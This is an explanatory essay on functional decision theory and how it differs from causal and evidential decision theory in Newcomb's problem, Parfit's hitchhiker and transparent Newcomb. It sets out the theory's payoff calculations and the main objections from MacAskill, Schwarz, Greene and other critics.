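# Functional decision theory in Parfit's hitchhiker, transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging

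## How functional decision theory treats what the agent has already seen

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given her beliefs and aims. According to its leading theories, she should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer theory that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to the two standard ones, causal and evidential decision theory. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation outside academic philosophy.

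FDT's most disputed recommendations concern three thought experiments. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver has rescued a traveller from the desert because she expected him to pay her afterwards, and the traveller, now safe in town, must decide whether to pay. In transparent Newcomb, an agent sees that two boxes are both full, and knows that the large prize is there only because someone predicted she would leave the small one behind. In counterfactual mugging, a stranger asks for money because a coin fell one way, and explains that if it had fallen the other way, she would have given a far larger sum to anyone she expected to pay when asked. Each agent can already see that paying, or leaving money behind, gains nothing, but FDT recommends it anyway. This recommendation depends on an unusual treatment of evidence, which is easiest to explain by starting with a problem where the agent has not yet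 seen anything relevant.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only box B, and left it empty otherwise. She is now gone. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Dollars stand for utility here and in all the cases, so $2,000 is twice as good as $1,000.

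Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Her choice cannot change what is in box B. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any p, so she takes both boxes. The predictor will usually have foreseen this, so she will usually leave with $1,000.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If she learned that she had one-boxed, box B would be 99% likely to be full, for an expected $990,000. If she learned that she had two-boxed, she would have a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected $11,000, so she takes one box.

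Under FDT, she chooses the output of her decision procedure that leads to the best expected outcome, counting everything that depends on that output. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) describes this as picking the output with "the best effects across all instances of that algorithm". The predictor made the forecast by modelling the agent's procedure, so an agent who supposes that the procedure returns "two boxes" must also suppose that the predictor probably foresaw it. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so she takes one box.

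EDT and FDT give different advice when a correlation has no such basis. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, cancer. EDT in its simple form advises against smoking, because smoking would be evidence of cancer. FDT, like CDT, permits smoking, because the lesion does not depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares think the example is badly confused, because it requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires. It still shows which correlations FDT ignores.

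### Subjunctive dependence

The relation that FDT preserves is called subjunctive dependence. It holds between two things, such as a choice and its prediction, that both depend on the output of the same function. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world might each compute 6288 + 1048. No signal passes between them, but anyone who reads 7336 on one display can be confident about the other, because both compute the same sum. A cosmic ray might cause an error in one of them, which weakens the link without destroying it. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has a similarly imperfect link to the agent.

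Ordinary causation is a special case of the relation. If a scribe copies whatever a calculator in Paris displays, her note depends on the output too. A coincidental match does not count as dependence. The Paris calculator and one in Tokyo may both be pink, but if the scribe had bought a green one instead, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink.

The philosopher William MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that a predictor need not model anyone's reasoning. She might know only that the agent is Scottish and that Scots tend to one-box. On the most natural reading, FDT then treats the link between choice and prediction as merely statistical and recommends two-boxing, although the usual case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her prediction. MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which function a physical process computes.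 A foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before every positive answer might be computing a different function, or the same one in another notation.

Abram Demski, defending FDT against MacAskill, partly accepts the point about the Scots, agreeing that it is not clear one should take one box when the predictor is so crude. He concedes that the calculators pose a serious challenge, though he thinks that other questions, such as which organisms suffer, also require facts about what a system computes. These objections are weaker in cases that stipulate a predictor who models the agent in detail, but they limit how much of ordinary life the theory can cover.

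### Where the observation goes

The three rules differ in a way that is easiest to see in symbols. Let x be what the agent has observed, a an act open to her, V the value of the outcome, and E an expectation taken over her probabilities P. "Argmaxₐ" means "the act a for which the following quantity is largest". Yudkowsky and Soares write the theories as follows:

- EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E( V | OBS = x, ACT = a )
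- CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x )
- FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E( V | do( FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a ) )

G is a graph of what depends on what. For CDT it contains only causal links, while for FDT it also contains logical and mathematical ones. The "do" operation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, carries the change forward to everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. The underlining marks a variable inside the agent's model that stands for the answer her procedure will give, so she can refer to that answer before she knows what it is.

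For each possible act, the FDT agent supposes that her procedure, given these beliefs and this observation, returned that act, and works out what else would be different. She then chooses the act with the best expected result.

The first two formulas condition on "OBS = x", which appears to the right of the bar. The agent has updated her probabilities on what she saw, so the sum no longer includes situations in which she would have observed something else. The FDT formula does not condition on the observation. Its x appears only in the label of the variable that the agent sets. If she observes y instead of x, she chooses her output for y instead of her output for x, but she evaluates either output using the same prior P, the probabilities she held before looking. This approach is usually called "updateless".

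Demski had told MacAskill that FDT is supposed to do best in expected utility as judged by the prior for the problem at hand. This sounds like ignoring evidence, and MacAskill gives an example to press the objection. Suppose a diner's prior was that she prefers avocado to hummus, but she has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. The avocado sandwich does best by her prior, but she should plainly take the hummus sandwich.

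Demski replies that the prior is used to rank responses to information, and that liking hummus and liking avocado are separate states of information. The best response according to the prior is to take whichever sandwich one likes. In an invented example, the prior gives avocado a 70% chance of being the favourite, the favourite is worth $10, and the other sandwich is worth $6. Always taking avocado has an expected value of 0.7 × $10 + 0.3 × $6 = $8.80, while always taking the favourite is worth $10. If only the output for "I prefer hummus" is varied, choosing hummus adds 0.3 × $10 = $3 to the total and choosing avocado adds 0.3 × $6 = $1.80, while the 70% branch contributes the same amount either way, so hummus is the better choice. A diner who had revised her beliefs would compare $10 with $6 and make the same choice, because the factor of 0.3 multiplies both options and cannot change their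 order.

The reply succeeds, and the arithmetic also shows where the two methods can disagree. They give the same answer as long as the agent's output for an observation matters only in situations where she makes that observation. They can give different answers when the output also matters in other situations, for instance because a predictor worked out what she would do on seeing x and used that to decide whether she would see x at all. An agent who has revised her beliefs after seeing x gives those other situations no weight, while the FDT agent gives them the weight they had at the start.

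### Acts, policies and two versions of the theory

The FDT formula above selects one act for one observation. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their notes that they prefer a version that selects a whole policy, a rule that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. The agent picks the policy first and then looks up the act it assigns to what she has seen. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents, and they use the version that selects acts because it is easier to explain.

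The companion paper *Cheating Death in Damascus* is less explicit about observations. In the 2017 version, Soares and Levinstein give an expected-utility formula for FDT in which the agent intervenes on FDT(P, G), with no x, although their informal account a page earlier lets the procedure take an input. They add in a footnote that their favoured version has "a few more important differences" and refer the reader to Wei Dai's 2009 updateless decision theory. The journal version (Levinstein and Soares 2020) also leaves observations out of the formulas for EDT and CDT, where the longer paper includes them. The difference seems to be more in presentation than in doctrine, because in the 2017 text an agent already holding a blackmail letter reasons updatelessly that paying might change whether she would have received it. But a reader who knew only those formulas could miss the feature that produces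 FDT's strangest advice.

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) interpret FDT as a variant of CDT with two independent changes. FDT chooses a decision rule instead of an act, without conditioning on observations, and it counts logical as well as physical dependence. The first change alone accounts for one-boxing when both boxes are transparent, since a version of CDT that chose rules using its prior probabilities would also one-box.

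### Supposing what cannot be true

FDT's main technical gap arises because it counts logical dependence. A function necessarily returns the output it does for a given input. If the agent's procedure in fact returns "one box" for some input, then "suppose it returned two boxes" is a counterpossible, a supposition that could not be true, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 came to something other than 7336. FDT requires working out what would follow from such a supposition, and there is no accepted theory of how to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

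The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) why the gap might be fatal. Mathematicians who suppose a falsehood in order to refute it accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If we falsely suppose that FDT recommends two-boxing, we can therefore derive both that box B is empty and that it contains a million dollars, so the supposition can't help us rank the options. Schwarz adds that an agent who stays certain of elementary arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out no longer has coherent probabilities. MacAskill makes a similar objection, that a world where a truth of arithmetic fails would have unrecognisable laws of nature and perhaps no atoms, and so would contain nothing of value for the agent to compare.

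Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated this difficulty and call it "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would hold if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent needs only a narrow class of counterpossibles, about how a predictor's forecast would change with her output, and people handle such questions fairly well. The analogy is imperfect because mathematicians do not know which side is impossible, whereas an FDT agent may be nearly sure what she will do. A better defence is that, under the formula, the agent changes one variable and follows the arrows in G rather than deriving consequences from a falsehood. That blocks the explosion Schwarz describes, but it does not explain how to determine which arrows belong in G. Pearl has an account of how to infer causal graphs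 from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this gap as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

There may be a way round this impossibility. Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that it arises only for an agent who is certain which function she runs. Most people lack that certainty, so they can treat it as an ordinary possibility that their procedure, whichever it is, returned a different answer. A program with access to its own code might be certain, though, and Yudkowsky and Soares have programs particularly in mind. Software is easier to copy than a human brain and often easier to predict, so AI systems should meet Newcomb-like problems often.

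Demski grants that the difficulty is serious. He would consider it damning if any other theory could avoid it, but he doubts that one can. He also observes that much of the dispute does not depend on it. If a problem involves a single agent and its description specifies the probabilities in advance, one can list every policy, calculate each one's expected value under the prior, and pick the best without supposing anything impossible.

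## Parfit's hitchhiker: paying after the rescue

The hitchhiker case began as an example about self-interest. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and offers her a great reward to take him home. He can't pay until they arrive, so he can only promise to. He is "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. He also knows that he is "never self-denying", meaning that he refuses to do anything he expects to lose by. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he would break the promise. The driver can tell, and she leaves him in the desert for the night.

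Parfit argues that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. A traveller who knows he will not pay after the rescue therefore cannot decide beforehand to keep his promise, even though that decision would get him home. If he can decide to pay, he must already believe that he sometimes acts against his own interests.

Parfit used the example to examine the Self-interest Theory, which holds that each person's supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible. The example shows that a person's life can go worse if he never acts against his own interests. Parfit denies that this refutes the theory. Under the theory, the traveller ought to become trustworthy if he can, so if he doesn't, the bad result comes from his failure to follow it. Similarly, a doctor isn't to blame when a patient dies after refusing his advice to move to a healthier climate. But the theory also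 implies that a man who wisely made himself trustworthy acts irrationally when he later hands over the reward. Parfit accepts this and calls it "rational irrationality".

### A fare and a lie detector

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to the city if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. To him, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. If he reaches the city, should he pay?

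A CDT agent refuses to pay. According to the Arbital entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, he reasons that now that he is in the city, nothing he does can physically cause him to be back in the desert. An EDT agent also refuses, although he would take one box in Newcomb's problem, where the box is opaque and his choice is evidence about its contents. In the city he already knows that he is safe, so he would learn from paying only that he was $1,000 poorer. Both agents can foresee in the desert that they will refuse, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly catch the lie and drive away.

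The traveller predicts what he would do in the city, and the driver only has to tell from his face whether he believes his own promise, so she does not need to simulate him. A CDT agent too naive to foresee that he would refuse to pay could promise sincerely and get the ride. The case therefore requires a traveller who understands his own decision procedure, but it avoids much of the worry about whether a predictor runs the same function as the agent.

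An FDT agent compares the outputs his procedure could give for the situation "safe in the city, with the driver waiting", using the probabilities he had before the rescue. Suppose death has a value of zero, and the driver mistakes 1% of honest promises for lies and 1% of lies for honest promises.

- Paying: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010
- Refusing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The FDT agent therefore pays. A CDT agent in the same position assigns the rescue a probability of 1 whether he pays or refuses, so he values paying at $999,000 and refusing at $1,000,000.

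At these prices, paying is the better policy even if the driver judges only slightly better than chance. If she judges payers and refusers with the same accuracy p, paying is better when p × $999,000 exceeds (1 − p) × $1,000,000, which happens when p is above about 50.03%. Arbital likewise notes that a driver who is fairly good at reading faces is enough, provided the traveller values the change in his chance of survival at more than $1,000. Higher fares require more accurate drivers. At $900,000 the threshold is about 91%, and with a 99% accurate driver, paying is the better policy for fares up to almost $990,000.

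### The argument from precommitment

The sum shows which policy does best by the traveller's earlier probabilities, but not that he should still use those probabilities in the city. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that he should. They make the argument for transparent Newcomb, but it applies equally here, since they consider the two problems equivalent.

1. In the desert, an agent who follows any of the three theories would bind himself to pay if he could, for instance by signing a contract that a court would enforce. For a CDT agent, signing would cause his promise to be honest and so raise his prospects from $10,000 to $989,010.
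2. The driver cares whether he will pay, and not what makes him pay. The contract helps only because it makes his payment predictable.
3. A man who predictably pays without a contract therefore gets the same benefit. He also saves the cost of the contract, and he need not have seen the problem coming.
4. So if it is rational to bind oneself to pay, it is rational to pay as though one had done so.

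Binding oneself in advance takes foresight and planning and can use up resources, and Yudkowsky and Soares call relying on it inelegant and impractical. An FDT agent does whatever he would ideally have bound himself to do, without having to bind himself.

Critics can accept every step of this argument except the last, which moves from what sort of person the hitchhiker should be in the desert to what he should do in the city. Yudkowsky and Soares support this step by claiming that the correct decision theory should endorse its own use. CDT does not meet this standard, because a CDT agent who had the chance would change himself to stop using CDT in future dilemmas of this kind, but would keep using it in any that had already begun. Yudkowsky and Soares ultimately rest the precommitment argument on the claim that FDT agents get more of what they want, which transparent Newcomb tests more directly.

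Some causal decision theorists accept the charge of inconsistency but hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this view to Burgess, in a 2004 paper, and Joyce, in a 2015 conversation. On this view, a traveller in the desert may rationally bind himself against a choice that would be rational in the city, because by then his situation has changed and his acts can no longer achieve the same things. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they prefer to reserve "rational" for procedures that our best theory of action endorses.

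That is more a preference about a word than an argument, and Parfit had already given a reason to resist it. If the traveller could become trustworthy only by changing his beliefs about rationality, the Self-interest Theory would tell him to believe some other theory. Parfit holds that the Self-interest Theory would not then fail in its own terms, because it is a theory about what to do and may recommend acquiring a useful false belief. Also, no theory can endorse itself in every situation. Schwarz points out that in a world where someone punishes agents for using FDT, an engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares can exclude such worlds as unfair, but then a theory has to pass the test of self-endorsement only in a selected class of problems.

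### From a good commitment to a rational act

Parfit also gives an example meant to show that it can be rational to acquire and keep a motive but irrational to act on it. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He begs the robber to go on torturing him, and because threats no longer work on him, the robber can only flee. In Parfit's view, it was rational for the man to take the drug, and it would be irrational for him to reverse its effects while the robber is in the house, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

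This argument works better against the general principle than against FDT. The robber gives up because he sees that the man will not open the safe. Leaving it shut protects the family, and FDT could recommend that to a sober man whose resolve the robber could see. Any injury the man does to himself while delirious is only a side effect of the drug and protects nobody. By contrast, the driver let the hitchhiker into the car because she foresaw that he would pay.

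Parfit has another argument that does not rely on side effects. Suppose the Self-interest Theory implies that people should make themselves believe it is rational to keep costly promises. If the theory is true, that belief is false, because the theory also implies that keeping such promises is irrational. If the theory is false, its implications can't support the belief. The same dilemma applies to CDT. CDT implies that binding oneself to pay is rational, but this can't show that paying is rational, because either CDT is right and paying is irrational, or CDT is wrong and its implications can't support paying. A defender of FDT can correctly reply that both sides accept the value of being bound and that this value does not depend on CDT. But someone can accept this and still hold CDT about acts, so the defender needs a further reason for judging the act by the commitment.

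In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill suggests evaluating anything that can be evaluated, whether an act, a character or a rule, by its own expected utility. Combined with CDT, this gives what he calls global CDT. On this view, the right sort of person to be in the desert is one who will pay, even though paying is the wrong act. He avoids the phrase "rational irrationality" because the rational disposition and the irrational act it produces are different things. He also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle whether they are assessing acts, agents or decision procedures. If they mean procedures, he says, FDT is not a rival to CDT.

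Global CDT is consistent and explains why the case seems puzzling, but it is less helpful as guidance. A traveller who can follow its verdict on the act, and leave without paying, lacks the disposition to pay that it recommended in the desert. Parfit thinks a person in this position can regard his irrational acts "with complacency", because it would be irrational to change the motives behind them. That may be the best attitude available, but a theory of rational choice loses some of its authority over what a person does if it implies that a sensible person should be content to choose irrationally.

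Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, finds a different gap in the argument. He takes "binding" to mean turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan, and he is somewhat sympathetic to the view that an ideally rational agent could do this. But an automaton makes no decisions. Schwarz makes this point about one-boxing, and it also applies to the hitchhiker: a bound traveller pays without choosing to, so his payment is not an example of a rational decision that an unbound traveller could copy. FDT's defenders can answer that the driver has no reason to distinguish an automaton from a man who deliberates and always pays. This explains why both men get the ride, but leaves open whether the second man has reasoned well.

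### Other ways to build in the commitment

Long before FDT, other philosophers had tried to show that if it is rational to make a commitment, it is rational to act on it. Parfit (2001) describes David Gauthier's view that because it is in our interests to be trustworthy, it is rational to act on that disposition, even when we know that the act itself will be worse for us. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, uses a more specific test. As MacIntosh (2022) summarizes it, it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects that doing so will leave one's life worse than if one had never formed it. The hitchhiker passes this test because, having paid, he is alive and $1,000 poorer, and without the intention he would probably be dead. Someone whose threat has failed does not pass if carrying it out would leave him worse off than if he had never made it. FDT has no such limit, because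 an FDT agent judges a policy by its average outcome over all the situations he might have been in, including those where the threat worked.

In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, from his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, an agent who has adopted a good plan carries it out, even at a point where he would choose differently if he had no plan. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, from 2010, doesn't require an actual plan. The agent does what he would have bound himself to do at the outset. Schwarz places this theory in the same family as FDT. Resolute choice and cohesive decision theory agree about the hitchhiker, who made a promise in the desert, but they can diverge when an agent never had the chance to plan.

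Some people sympathetic to FDT would rather give up the word "rational" than argue over it. They suggest calling the subject "commitment theory" and leaving the question of which acts are rational to decision theory. Commitment theory would study how people should bind their future selves, including to acts that decision theorists call irrational. A person would make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed himself to. From then on he would act as FDT recommends, out of a kind of loyalty to his past self.

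This makes the payment easier to understand without claiming that a choice made in the city can affect a rescue that is already over. But the commitment is a psychological change that someone has to bring about, and it might not survive a hard case. It is also unclear why a traveller who first hears of the idea in the city, with the money in his hand, should make the commitment before he walks away instead of afterwards. Under FDT he should pay whether or not he ever committed himself, so the two accounts differ in substance.

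### Gratitude, promises and the sleeper's leg

Many people feel that the traveller ought to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the more common view of transparent Newcomb is that one should take both boxes, although they think the two problems have the same structure. They suggest that the difference in intuitions may come from the presentation, since death in the desert is vivid and a traveller who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved his life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. This is reasonable, but it also weakens their case. If paying seems right because of gratitude or respect for promises, the hitchhiker gives FDT much less intuitive support than it appears to.

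We can test how much these motives contribute by removing them. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) imagines that everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy simulates each sleeper to find out whether, thirty years after waking, he would painfully cut off his own leg for no benefit. She wakes only the people she predicts would do it, and waking up is very good for them. Thirty years later, should a man who has woken cut off his leg?

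The arithmetic resembles the hitchhiker's. Suppose, for illustration, that waking is worth $1,000,000 and the leg $100,000. The policy of cutting is then worth 0.999 × $900,000 = $899,100 and the policy of keeping the leg is worth 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000, so FDT recommends cutting. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, because the man is already awake and nothing he does to his leg can make that more likely. He grants that the disposition may be a good one to have, but says that decision theory is about whether the act is rational at the time of acting. He says defenders of FDT need an argument for treating whether the disposition is good and whether the act is rational as the same question.

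The sleeper promised nothing and nobody gains from his injury, so neither gratitude nor good faith gives him a reason to go ahead. Anyone who would pay the driver but keep the leg seems to be relying on something other than FDT. But the comparison is imperfect, because the sleeper's case also involves pain, mutilation and a thirty-year delay. A closer match is a traveller whose driver asked for no promise, rescued him only because she foresaw that he would burn $1,000 in an empty street, and left at once. FDT recommends burning the money, just as it recommends paying the driver the same sum in the original case. Most people's reasons for paying a rescuer no longer apply, which leaves only the claim that he should act as he would have bound himself to act.

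Schwarz thinks those ordinary reasons can lead a CDT agent to make the choices FDT recommends. A blackmail victim who is too proud to give in will refuse to pay, and a prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will not inform on her. Neither needs a new decision theory. To design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. Suppose that cheating his rescuer would trouble the traveller as much as losing $5,000. He would then pay the $1,000 once he reached the city, and because he can foresee this, he can promise honestly. His prospects in the desert are worth $989,010, the same as the FDT agent's. When a reader brought up Parfit's hitchhiker in defence of FDT, Schwarz wondered how much of the case for the theory depends on simplistic assumptions about utility, since real people also care about integrity, reputation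 and doing the right thing.

A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that this approach abandons the distinction between an agent's goals and his strategies. It does change the problem, which stipulated that the traveller loses $1,000 by paying and nothing by refusing, so it doesn't show what an agent with only those concerns should do. However, it shows that the success of trustworthy people in ordinary life is weak evidence for FDT, because CDT agents with common human feelings would succeed in the same way. Such feelings wouldn't help the sleeper, unless he had a very unusual desire to cut off his leg.

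Feelings may also determine which policies a human traveller can carry out. Parfit notes that a traveller would do even better to appear trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat. He reports Gauthier's answer that people are too "translucent" to do this reliably, because they sometimes fail to hide their real intentions. Even an honest man may be unable to make himself appear fully trustworthy merely by seeing that it would save him. The best he can do might be to become genuinely willing to pay, for instance by dwelling on what he will owe the driver. Gratitude would then let him carry out the policy that FDT recommends. A CDT agent in the desert would have the same reason to cultivate gratitude, since it would cause the driver to believe him.

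## Transparent Newcomb: leaving a visible $1,000 behind

In transparent Newcomb, an agent stands in front of two transparent boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected her to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full, and is empty otherwise. The predictor is right 99% of the time. The agent sees that both boxes are full and must decide whether to take only box B or both. Unlike the agent in Parfit's hitchhiker, she has not been rescued and has promised nothing.

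Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Gary Drescher, who published it in 2006, but the idea is older. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) quotes a variant from a paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, first published in 1978. In their variant, the subject takes the contents of the opaque box and sees what they are before deciding whether to take the other $1,000. The later version adds that the prediction concerns the agent's response to two full boxes, so an agent who finds box B empty can take the $1,000 without affecting her chance of the large prize.

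The payoffs match the hitchhiker's, except that every outcome is $1,000 better, because box A is available even when box B is empty.

| Prediction | What follows | Hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will give up $1,000 | Gives it up | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Will give up $1,000 | Keeps it | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Will keep $1,000 | No rescue, or an empty box B | $0 | $1,000 |

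Adding the same bonus to every policy's payoff cannot change which policy is best, so a theory that uses only these payoffs and probabilities must recommend the same policy in both cases.

### The sum and what it leaves in

CDT and EDT agents are both certain that box B is full. They compare $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for box B alone, and take both.

An FDT agent evaluates her two possible outputs using her prior, as the hitchhiker did. Let q be the chance that she takes both boxes when box B is empty.

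- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

She has no reason to leave $1,000 beside an empty box, so q should be 1. One-boxing is then worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000.

The FDT paper's treatment of this case contains two slips. It prints $10,010 as "$110,00", and its FDT formula includes the condition "OBS = full", which belongs in the formulas for CDT and EDT. Taken literally, that condition would remove every branch in which box B is empty. Taking only box B would then yield $1,000,000 and taking both boxes $1,001,000, so FDT would recommend taking both. The paper's calculation after the formula keeps the branches in which box B is empty, as the general FDT formula requires.

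When the FDT agent considers taking both boxes, she imagines that her decision procedure returns "both" when she sees two full boxes. The predictor would probably have foreseen this and left box B empty, so she pictures herself looking at an empty box B rather than leaving with $1,001,000. She uses this imagined scenario only to rank the procedure's possible outputs. She still believes that both boxes in front of her are full, and she does not think that her choice sends a signal into the past.

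Schwarz objects that this is a strange way to evaluate an act. In ordinary English, if she took both boxes she would get both sums, because both are there. He points out that FDT sometimes evaluates an act using only scenarios in which nobody performs it. Here, scenarios with only one full box get 99% of the weight in evaluating "take both full boxes". He advises Yudkowsky and Soares to stop making claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and to say only that she supposes a different output from FDT. The calculations would stay the same, but the agent could no longer explain her choice by saying that she would be poorer if she took the $1,000. Defenders of FDT would need another explanation of why the supposition should guide her.

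### Utility, information and dominance

Yudkowsky and Soares answer mainly by pointing to results. Any predictor who can follow the reasoning above knows that CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, so those agents almost always find box B empty, while FDT agents almost always find it full. They add that supporters of every theory would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be odd if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

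They also argue that EDT violates a principle economists commonly hold, that a fully rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. If an EDT agent wears a blindfold, and the predictor knows she will, she faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, takes one box and expects $990,000. With her eyes open she expects $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 not to see. The FDT agent expects $990,000 blindfolded and $990,010 with her eyes open, since she can take the $1,000 when the predictor has wrongly left box B empty.

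This is a serious problem for EDT but not for CDT. A CDT agent takes both boxes with or without the blindfold and expects $11,000 either way, so it would pay nothing for the blindfold.

Causal decision theorists usually appeal instead to dominance. One act dominates another if switching to it, with the rest of the world held constant, is sometimes better and never worse. Whatever box B contains, taking box A as well adds $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the argument depends on what one holds constant. They compare changing the agent's act while keeping the prediction fixed to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If one instead holds constant how the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure, switching from one box to two makes her worse off. Every theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot decide between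 them.

This is logically correct, and it stops the causal theorist from presenting dominance as neutral between the theories. But it is less reassuring here than in the opaque case, where the agent does not know what the box contains and it is natural to let her estimate vary with her choice. In the transparent case she can see the money, yet under FDT's notion of dominance she must still treat the contents as varying with her choice.

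### Who gets more

Whether FDT agents do better depends on which people are compared. Suppose 100 people who would take one box and 100 who would take both each face the case once, and the predictor makes one mistake in each group. Of the one-boxers, 99 find a full box and leave with $1,000,000, and one finds it empty and leaves with $1,000. Of the two-boxers, 99 leave with $1,000, and one finds a full box and leaves with $1,001,000. One-boxers average $990,010 and two-boxers average $11,000. But among the 100 people who saw a full box, the one who took both boxes did best.

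Schwarz thinks the relevant comparison is among those 100. Anyone facing a box, whether full or empty, fares better by following CDT. He accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he would judge a theory by its results over a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. On that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better. He admits that he cannot prove his test is better.

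In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between several tests. Sometimes they mean the utility of agents who follow a theory, sometimes the average if the same dilemma came up repeatedly, and sometimes what an agent would get in possible worlds other than her own. If they mean lifetime utility, the best procedure depends on what the world is like, and for humans it would be a set of rough rules, since nobody can constantly compute expected utilities. In reply to the example of the daughter, he argues that a parent who already knew what was in the boxes, when the daughter did not, would hope that she followed CDT. The two sides imagine the parent's wish at different times, one before the prediction and the other after it, so the example doesn't resolve their disagreement.

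Greene tries to make the choice of test explicit. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist running a drug trial, who varies one thing, controls for the rest and compares average results. If the experimenter varies the act and keeps the prediction fixed, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in both the opaque and the transparent case. If she varies the agent's decision theory and lets the predictor respond to it, theories that recommend taking one box yield far more in both cases. Greene thinks the two camps are running different experiments. He favours a "success-first" standard, under which the experimenter varies the theory. Weak abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep people from their goals, and he finds it odd to count rationality as another obstacle.

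This explains why neither side's figures persuade the other, and it gives one-boxing a motive that does not depend on FDT's unusual suppositions. A causal decision theorist can still accept the result of both trials and say that the question was about the act. Greene's standard, which measures what adopting a theory causes, also supports less than FDT claims. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, he holds that the trial tests whatever produced the agent and not the agent's rationality. FDT recommends taking one box in that case too, provided the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure.

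### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares set aside problems that punish agents for following a particular theory. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma. Newcomb's predictor is fair in this sense, since she cares only whether people take one box, not why.

They concede that they cannot make the definition precise. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes any agent who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while CDT and EDT agents might win. The game seems rigged, even though the punishment depends only on what each agent does. They would like to compare the FDT agent's score with a CDT agent's score in a matching game, where the copy is of the CDT agent, but they know of no general way to construct such a game.

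Schwarz thinks the definition also begs the question. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome depends partly on the contents of the box, which the agent cannot control. Greene similarly requires that the rule for rewards make no essential reference to the agent's theory. This condition excludes a demon who kills CDT agents, but it is unclear whether it excludes the copy case, because the rule there refers only to an act, namely whichever one FDT recommends.

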